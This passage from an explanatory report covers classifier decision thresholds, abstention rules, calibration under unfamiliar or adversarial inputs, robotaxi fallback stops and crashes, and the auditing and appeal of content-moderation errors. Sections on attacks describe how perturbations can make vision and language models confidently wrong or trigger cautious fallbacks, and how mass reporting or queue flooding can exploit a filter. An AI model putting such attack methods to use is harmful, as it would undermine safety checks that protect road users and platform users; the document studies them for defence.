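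Operators can also try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total error, weighting false positives and misses by how serious each is. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared this method with the formula on a filter for malicious edits, and the threshold chosen by testing had the lower weighted error. When a false positive counted more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best tested threshold was 1, which in effect switched the filter off.

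### When violations are rare

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of 100 million daily posts break the rules. A filter catches 95 per cent of these 100,000 violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 99.9 million posts.

| | Violating posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95,000 | 499,500 |
| Left up | 5,000 | 99,400,500 |

Only 95,000 of 594,500 removals (16 per cent) are correct. For half to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag at most about 0.095 per cent of harmless posts, less than a fifth of its present rate.

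Whether the filter is worth running depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false positive. If a false positive has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 9, the day's weighted errors total 499,500 + 45,000 = 544,500 with the filter and 900,000 without it. The filter therefore helps, even though five in six of its removals are wrong. If both errors have a weight of 1, the totals are 504,500 with the filter and 100,000 without it, and the platform would do better to leave everything up.

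Despite this comparison, the threshold could still be too low. The 16 per cent is an average over all the removed posts, and those that barely passed the threshold are less likely to be violations. If only 3 per cent of them are, removing them does more harm than good, and the operator should raise the threshold even though the filter as a whole is useful.

### Letting the classifier decline to decide

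The system does not have to choose between acting and doing nothing. *Abstention* means that the classifier declines to decide and hands the case to a person or to a default action. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile. Suppose that either error costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*, which is less than a half. *Chow's rule*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two categories, is then:

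- act if *p* > 1 − *c*
- abstain if *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*
- do nothing if *p* < *c*.

With *c* at 0.2, the classifier decides alone when it is more than 80 per cent sure either way.

The same reasoning covers unequal costs. If a human review costs *d* and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

*d*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *d*/*F*.

With *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the platform should send posts with probabilities between 0.056 and 0.5 to reviewers. If *d* is above 0.9, review is never worthwhile. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the platform should add the expected cost of those mistakes to *d*.

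A classifier that abstains more often usually makes fewer errors but leaves more cases for someone else to decide. Researchers call the share of cases the classifier decides its *coverage* and the average loss on those cases its *risk* (*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, 2026). If a platform's staff can review 100,000 of 100 million posts a day, coverage has to be at least 99.9 per cent. Sending them the least certain 5 per cent would give them 50 times as many posts as they can review.

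*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes decisions that each depend only on their own costs from decisions that allocate a fixed number of places. Chow's rule assumes the first kind, but a review queue has a fixed number of places. The operator can adapt the rule by raising *d*, the cost of a review, above the reviewer's wages until only 100,000 posts fall into the range sent to review. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) also moves a threshold to fit a limited resource.

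If missing a violating post does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing an acceptable one, review is most useful for posts with about a 0.1 probability of violating the rules. Counting a wrongful removal as 1 unit of harm, leaving such a post up and removing it both cause 0.9 units of harm on average, which a correct review would prevent. At a probability of 0.5, removal causes only 0.5 units on average, so review prevents less. A platform that sends reviewers the posts closest to 0.5 is therefore using their time badly.

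*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks a confidence threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate among the cases the classifier accepts above that threshold. In the simplest case, the threshold is fixed and people check 299 randomly chosen decisions above it. If they find no mistakes, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate above the threshold is below 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the ones people checked.

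### Whether confidence survives unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Approximate probabilities may be good enough in ordinary use. The serious problem is that a classifier can be most confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data.

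*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured how far classifiers fall short of an ideal one that abstains on every case it would get wrong before any it would get right. The gap grew as the inputs moved away from the training data, for instance when the researchers rotated or stretched artificial data. The paper describes the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". *Temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make its scores less extreme, improved calibration but did not close the gap. With two categories, the division changes the scores but not their order, so the classifier still abstains on the same cases first.

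*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite and aerial images, and measured how much accuracy rose when the least confident 10 per cent of classifications were dropped. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 images wrong. If eight of the ten images it drops are errors, accuracy on the rest rises from 80 to 87 per cent. If only two are errors, accuracy stays at 80 per cent. The gain fell to zero as the researchers degraded the images. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning that they were more likely to be right about the images they dropped than about those they kept.

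A video model can be overconfident when it has seen too little of a video. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini answered questions about videos with a third of the usual frames, and its confidence changed only modestly. A car with a partly blocked camera might have a similar problem, although the experiment did not involve driving.

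Attacks can make a classifier's errors look certain. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, against three strong white-box attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 1/255 of its range. On most of the 16 image collections, the attacks lowered both the model's accuracy and its uncertainty. A filter that abstained only when CLIP was uncertain would have passed many of these errors without review.

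Better calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily make confidence scores more reliable under attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied language models that state how confident they are. One method of obtaining that confidence was much better calibrated than the alternatives, but attacks changed its scores more and caused more errors.

These tests show that an operator cannot assume a strange or hostile input will get a low confidence score. They don't show how often confidence fails in commercial driving systems or platforms' filters, because none of them used one. An operator can instead measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples, and have the classifier abstain when the distance is large. *ShiftGuard* compares such distances with ordinary confidence. According to earlier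 research it cites, simple confidence is hard to beat on well-trained image classifiers, and the best choice depends on the classifier. An operator therefore has to test both methods on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar.

### What an unsure car can do

Slowing down is the mildest response. A car that slows from 35 to 25 miles an hour has 40 per cent more time to examine a sign, and its braking distance falls by almost half. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, lists a temporary reduction in top speed among the permitted strategies. On a motorway, however, a much slower car is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

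If slowing is not enough, the car carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which the regulation defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car should stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless it has a severe failure. Stopping from 65 miles an hour at that rate takes about 106 metres and seven seconds. The car may leave this state only after its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

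The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is stronger than the definition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but five months later described a stop made "in order to reduce the risk". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the stopped car may still be in an unacceptable position. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually dangerous, while stopping on the hard shoulder or a slow street is usually less so. Moving the car again is also risky, because a faulty car may swerve or lose its connection halfway.

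In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, which had no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the crash and finds that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious.

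The same article reports 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These rear-end crashes are weak evidence against fallback stops because, by the article's breakdown, 24 of the 48 Waymos were waiting at a stop sign or light, and most of the others were moving, yielding or at a pick-up or drop-off, as a human driver might have been.

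Stopping can also be too late or too abrupt. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Texas stopped between a railway crossing's barrier and the tracks because it calculated that stopping before the barrier would risk a collision from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. Waymo said the car was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and in no danger from the train. In November, another Waymo stopped on the tracks at a San Diego station as the barriers came down, then reversed through a barrier after its two passengers had got out, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Nobody was hurt, and the local transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

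A fallback also depends on the car understanding its surroundings, which may be what has failed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her underneath, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging. The car had already stopped, so a person would have had time to look. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues more generally that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the car carries it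 out without analysing its environment.

Needless stops matter more as a fleet grows. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI examined. As an illustration with invented rates, if the cars stopped needlessly once every 10,000 miles and one in 1,000 of those stops led to a crash, 100 million miles would include 10,000 needless stops and ten crashes. Lowering the threshold for stopping may prevent some rare collisions, but the operator has to weigh these against the crashes that the extra stops cause.

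Regulators may not receive the figures needed for that comparison. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, accepts several ways of reaching a "mitigated risk condition", from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Before the vote, the engineering body SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the text required no report when a car stopped successfully but in an unsafe place.

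Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should not drive automatically where a fallback stop would leave them in an unacceptable position. A company could apply this when it maps where its cars may drive, for example by excluding a freeway section without a shoulder. It would lose some routes, but people would make the difficult decision in advance, without time pressure.

### What a filter can do with a doubtful post

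A platform can let a doubtful post pass, show it to fewer people, or hold it until somebody has reviewed it. Holding does little harm if the post is still useful after the review. A flood warning reviewed two hours after the flood is no longer useful. In such cases the operator should count the harm as *F*, even if the platform later approves the post.

Limiting a post's reach looks like a compromise, but simple arithmetic gives little support for it. Suppose that the cost of either error is proportional to the number of people affected. If the platform shows the post to a share *k* of its usual audience, the average cost is

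*k* × *pM* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is a straight line in *k*, so it is lowest at *k* = 0 or *k* = 1, unless it is the same for every *k*. The table uses *F* = 1 and *M* = 9.

| Probability of a violation | Let it pass | Show it to a fifth of its audience | Hold it until it is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

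Limiting a post's reach is worthwhile when harm is not proportional to reach, for instance if a false rumour becomes much harder to correct once it has spread widely. It can also help the platform gather information before deciding. The platform might show a post to 200 people, wait for complaints, and then release or remove it. However, those 200 people bear the risk, and a complaint may be malicious. Authors may also not notice that their audience has shrunk, and would then have no reason to ask for a correction.

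*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that most research on abstention assumes the system gives no answer. A feed that ranks posts still has to put a post somewhere when the classifier is unsure about it. If the designers don't choose a default, the post passes. That is the right choice for most posts but a poor one for a livestream of violence, where *M* is very high.

### Independent sensors

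A second sensor can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 per cent of obstacles. But if heavy spray causes a tenth of the camera's misses and also blinds the lidar, both miss at least 0.1 per cent, ten times as many. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend different kinds of equipment as well as more of it. They cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding more identical backup components could not make failures extremely rare.

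The car also needs a rule for when its two sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it rarely misses one, but it brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch report that sudden braking, often for debris that was not there, was the most common cause of injury to people testing self-driving cars. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but it misses nearly 2 per cent of obstacles.

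The protection doesn't work when only one sensor can supply the information. Lidar can confirm that a board is beside the ramp, but usually not what is printed on it. A map is independent of the camera and records permanent signs, but it may not include a closure that began an hour ago.

### Rules for checking the planned manoeuvre

A separate program can check each planned manoeuvre against fixed rules before the car carries it out. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

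*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *w* the speed of the vehicle in front and *ρ* the car's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at rate *a* until it responds and then brakes only at rate *b*, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate *B*. With both vehicles travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour), a response time of half a second, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 40 metres. The program rejects any plan that would bring the car closer than this.

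The car is mathematically guaranteed not to hit the vehicle in front as long as the measured speeds and distance are right, its brakes achieve *b* on that road surface, and the vehicle in front does not brake harder than *B*. If that vehicle hit something immovable that had fallen off a lorry, it would slow down faster than *B* and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The check also uses the same model of the car's surroundings as the planner. A rule against entering closed lanes could have stopped a Waymo car that recognised a construction zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard. If the car never recognised the zone, the rule could not have helped, because the ramp would have looked open and driving down it at a safe distance from other traffic would have broken no rule.

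### Certified robustness

The evidence from the attacks and defences described earlier covers only attacks that somebody has tried. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's label for a particular input.

*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, obtains such a proof by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the label that most copies receive. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label has a probability of at least *q*, which must be above a half, no change smaller than

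*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can make another label win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixel values.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, *σ* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the proof covers changes of only about 0.0015 each, less than half of one brightness step in a normal image file. A black sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels of a white area produces a change of about 35, some 60 times the certified limit. Other certification methods cover small patches, but their guarantees also hold only for attacks within limits set in advance.

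The calculation also takes time. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, the classifier has to process about 690 copies to establish that *q* is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The proof shows only that the label is stable, so if the classifier misreads the original sign, it may be provably certain to misread the slightly altered one too.

A system that abstains when unsure needs its confidence to be stable as well as its label, because an attack may change only the confidence. *CalCErt* (2026) extends certification to calibration, and computes limits on how much worse the match between confidence scores and observed frequencies can get under changes of bounded size. It reports usable limits in 220 combinations of medical image tasks, models and disturbances. These limits also apply only up to the certified size, so they wouldn't cover a large sticker.

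### Attacks that trigger the fallback

Attackers can also exploit a cautious fallback by making the classifier unsure without making it wrong. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates inputs on which a network is underconfident, to train a better one. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that distorts many kinds of uncertainty estimate without changing any prediction.

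Suppose an altered sign makes every passing robotaxi stop in its lane for 30 seconds. If 20 robotaxis pass in an hour, they block the lane for up to ten minutes. Cars that share the same software may also all fail at once. Engadget reports that a malfunction, not an attack, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. If each stopped car also sends a remote agent a request for help, the requests could cause a backlog like the one Waymo had in San Francisco.

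Operators can reduce needless stops by triggering the fallback only if a problem persists, but this also delays necessary stops. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes a similar approach to automated parking. If a positioning error briefly makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, the car may continue once it has confirmed where it is. Recognised misuse or damage, however, must lead directly to a minimal risk condition.

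In content filtering, an attacker can use the fallback against someone else. If the platform holds every post that attracts many complaints, an attacker can organize mass reports to delay a rival's announcement until it is useless, even if no reviewer decides that it breaks the rules. The platform could give more weight to complaints from accounts whose earlier complaints were justified.

The default action when the review queue is full needs the same care. If the filter lets doubtful posts through when reviewers are too busy, a fraudster can fill the queue with borderline posts and then publish the scam. If it holds them, the fraudster's posts can delay those of honest users for hours. Limiting the number of doubtful posts per account makes the queue harder to fill. For example, with a limit of 50 a day, an attacker would need 2,000 accounts to fill a queue of 100,000 in a day. Ranking the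 queue by expected viewers also helps, because reviewers then see a fast-spreading scam before posts that few people are likely to view.

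## Finding and correcting errors after the decision

Whatever threshold an operator chooses, some wrong decisions will take effect. People can find them afterwards by checking a sample of decisions or hearing from those affected. The operator can then restore a post or repair the software.

### Checking a random sample

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, including decisions to leave a post up, which reviewers otherwise rarely see. Reviewers should judge each case before they see the classifier's label, because people accept more bad advice when they see it before making their own judgment.

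Suppose they check *n* decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 3,000 random decisions contain no errors, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. Over 100 million decisions a day, that still allows 100,000 errors a day.

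At 30 seconds each, 3,000 checks take one reviewer about four days. To bring the limit down to 1,000 errors a day, reviewers would have to check 300,000 decisions without finding a mistake, which is 417 days of work for one person.

The reviewers' own mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If 0.1 per cent of decisions are wrong and reviewers mistake 1 per cent of the correct ones for errors, the measured error rate will be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true figure. According to Meta's *Precision metric*, the company may have two people label each sampled item and a third settle disagreements.

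A change in reviewer training can alter an audit's result. Late in 2025, Meta's estimate of how much adult nudity and sexual activity people saw on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how people labelled the sample. Meta also plans to use AI to help with these measurements. If the model that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the model that filters posts, the audit will count those mistakes as correct decisions.

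### Sampling rare errors

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything rare. *Stratified sampling* divides the decisions into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by the size of the group. If group *h* contains *Nₕ* decisions, and reviewers find *eₕ* errors among the *nₕ* they check, then

estimated total errors = Σ *Nₕ* × *eₕ*/*nₕ*.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company estimates its number of wrongful removals. Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals for that type and adds up the results.

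Suppose there are 300 million spam removals, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and 6 million removals for violence, of which 10 per cent are wrong. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 59 removals for violence, and the estimated error rate for that group would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. With 1,500 removals sampled from each group, it would typically be off by 0.8 points. Applying the spam error rate to both groups would give an estimate of 60,000 wrongful removals for violence, when the actual number is 600,000.

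Reviewers can look for missed violations in a similar way, by grouping the posts left up by score and checking more of those just below the threshold. They still need a large sample of the lowest-scoring posts, because these include any scam that the classifier confidently mistook for a harmless post. If 98 million posts have very low scores and 1,000 checks find no violations, the group could still contain as many as 294,000. Reducing that limit to 9,800 would take 30,000 checks that find no violations.

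An operator also has to decide whether to sample posts or views. Facebook (2019) estimated the *prevalence* of violations by labelling a sample of content that people had seen, so a post with a million views counted far more than one with ten. Sampling views works well for missed violations, which do more harm the more people see them. It is less suitable for wrongful removals, because a removed post gets no further views, even if its author badly needed them. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

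The same mistakes can look trivial or serious depending on whether they are measured as a share of all content or of removals. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, its precision that quarter was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, so up to 10 per cent of removals on Facebook and 13 per cent on Instagram were wrong. Wrongful removals came to at least 52.7 million, or about 570,000 a day.

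In the following quarter, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. An audit that sampled only one day could easily have missed the increase, so operators need to sample continuously.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

An *appeal* is a request for the operator to reconsider a decision that has already taken effect. The operator receives appeals without having to sample decisions, but they don't measure the error rate, because the people affected choose whether to appeal. The table compares two invented platforms, assuming that every appeal is decided correctly.

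| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,800 | 90,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 10% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes, but its appeals succeed only a fifth as often. Some users never notice that their post was removed, and others don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Spammers may appeal against every removal. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta excludes some cases involving extreme safety concerns from appeal, so its appeal figures don't include mistakes in those cases.

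The 97.6 per cent precision mentioned earlier comes from later checks of TikTok's automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. In the second half of 2025, however, TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent of the decisions that EU users complained about. Both figures can be correct if the users who complain are mostly those who were treated wrongly.

TikTok's error rate is harder to reconcile with the number of decisions it reversed. It reported 259 million actions on its own initiative in the EU in that half-year, so an error rate of 2.4 per cent would mean about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, even though it received only one complaint for every 17 actions. The two figures may cover different decisions, since users can also complain when TikTok rejects a report, and a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. But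 if they cover the same decisions, the checks missed many errors. Appeals can therefore provide a rough minimum number of errors, but not an error rate.

### Reversal rates in the EU

The most comparable figures come from the reports that large platforms file under the DSA. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the figures for the second half of 2025.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed fully or partly |
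|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not given |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints. The European Commission reports a reversal rate of 30 per cent across 165 million complaints over the first two years of the Digital Services Act.

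The marketplaces' rates may be very high partly because some sellers supply a missing document when they complain, in which case the original removal could have been reasonable. YouTube's low rate may mean that it attracts an unusual number of spurious complaints, or that it rejects too many good ones. The DSA allows a platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from a person who submits "manifestly unfounded complaints", and YouTube recorded 1.5 million such suspensions. Having outsiders check a random sample of rejected complaints would help to distinguish between these explanations.

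People could review every one of these complaints. The 45.3 million decided in six months amount to about 246,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 342 people working every day. Five minutes would be more realistic for a disputed case, and would take about 3,400 reviewers across all the platforms. So even when a filter makes too many decisions for people to check beforehand, a person can still check every decision that somebody disputes.

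### Taking the dispute outside the platform

EU users who disagree with a platform's decision can also go to an independent out-of-court body, usually for free, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

He also reports that 85.5 per cent of decided disputes went against the platform. That figure probably reflects missing evidence more than wrongful removals. Appeals Centre Europe, a large dispute body, separates the two in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, but in 72 per cent of them the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the user won by default. With these defaults included, platforms lost 88 per cent of the decisions. In the roughly 2,900 cases where staff could examine the content, they disagreed with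 the platform in 59 per cent.

| Dispute | Decided after examining the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up after a report | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended account | under 150 | 35% |

These users had enough patience and confidence to pursue a dispute for an average of 65 days, so the percentages are even less representative than ordinary appeal rates. Campaign groups also submitted many of the hate speech disputes. The results still show that the platforms' own procedures left many mistakes uncorrected.

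Users who win a dispute may still get no remedy, because the rulings are not binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in a larger role for such bodies. But that interest does not easily explain such a large difference between TikTok and Meta.

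### Wrongful suspensions on Facebook and Instagram

Losing an account harms people more than losing a post, because they also lose their contacts, photographs and sometimes their income. In July 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes similar cases, including an account devoted to a young woman's dogs. Meta restored that account and wrote "We got this wrong", but only after a local television station intervened.

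In March 2026, Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta said that its older tools, not its new language models, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about, so these cases are not evidence against the new models. They do show that Meta's appeals process could fail.

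In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board upheld a ban on someone who had threatened a journalist, but criticised Meta's wider handling of disabled accounts. The Board had received over 750 public comments, largely from people who did not understand why they had lost an account or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they could not appeal, or that no person seemed to have considered their appeal.

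Nobody can calculate an error rate from these stories, because people who deserved a ban may also protest and journalists choose the most striking cases. The stories are better evidence about the appeals process. When Meta restores an account within days of a reporter's call, the facts that justify restoring it were probably also available during the appeal.

An audit of posts would also miss some wrongful suspensions. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, and the accounts were then suspended over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, a reviewer who saw only the posts would rightly call them violations but could not tell that Rodney had not posted them. Auditors checking suspensions therefore need to examine the whole account, including changes of password and location.

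People in this position have few other ways to challenge the decision. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. It also received the content it needed in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts. According to Dupré, Meta told the Guardian that claims of political enforcement were "baseless". An outside auditor could compare error rates in random samples of suspended accounts from different political groups, since a list of complaints cannot settle the matter.

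### Whether reasons help people contest a decision

An explanation can have practical value again at this stage, because the person reading it has time and can at least choose whether to appeal. The earlier formula for the value of information shows how much a reason might be worth. Suppose an appeal takes an author 1 unit of effort and a successful one is worth 10 units. With no reason given, the author has an 8 per cent chance of success, so appealing is not worthwhile. Now suppose one author in 20 receives a reason that plainly does not fit, such as "selling prescription drugs" for a post about antique medicine bottles, and 60 per cent of appeals in such cases succeed. Those authors gain 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5 units on average by appealing, while the others still do better to accept the decision. Averaged over all authors, the reason is worth 0.25 units, and the whole gain goes to those whose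 reason did not fit.

To contest a decision effectively, a user needs to know the specific reason for it. Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her accounts in September 2026, learned only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her the case was closed, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). She could not have known what evidence to offer, and there was hardly time for anyone to consider it.

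Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. In a separate survey of 907 Reddit users, those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. Both results are correlations, and communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways. The results suggest that explanations help people follow the rules, but they don't show whether explanations help people overturn mistakes.

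Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested appeals in an online experiment about a moderation decision on Facebook. None of their appeal designs made participants see the process as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal did. Many participants objected to automated moderation itself or to its inconsistency, which a better appeal design could not fix. The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show whether any of the designs would help wrongly treated people win their appeals more often.

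A direct test would take decisions that independent reviewers had already found to be wrong, randomly give the affected users either a specific or a vague reason, and compare how many in each group appealed and won. Platforms could easily run this test, but no such study appears to have been published.

Even a specific reason is of little use if the appeal form doesn't let users respond to it. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta did not let users explain their disagreement or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. The Oversight Board recommends letting users give written reasons for an appeal.

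### Recordings, crash reports and recalls

After a car crash, investigators start with recordings. The event data recorder in an ordinary US car typically stores speed, braking and similar data from the few seconds before the crash, but no pictures, so investigators could not use it to determine whether a classifier had misclassified a sign.

Engineers can use stratified sampling here too, by checking every recorded approach to a school bus instead of random hours of driving. They can't rely on the software's labels to find those approaches, because a bus that the software failed to recognise won't be labelled "school bus". Instead, they can search by place and time, such as school routes in the early morning, or use outside records. In Austin, for example, cameras on the school district's buses could record a violation whether or not the Waymo car had detected the bus.

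Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or shortly before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes within five days and many others monthly. Like appeals, these reports are a biased sample of errors. Companies need not report a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, but they may have to report one that another driver hits from behind at a red light. NHTSA also warns that the data do not include miles driven, so they do not give a crash rate.

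The reports also depend on the company's honesty. After the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation.

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to notify NHTSA within five working days. For a robotaxi, the remedy is often a software update, which can correct every car without a visit to a garage, whereas human drivers have to be corrected individually. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo updated the whole fleet by mid-January and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February. Software updates can also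 spread a new fault, as a routine release did before the Austin recall.
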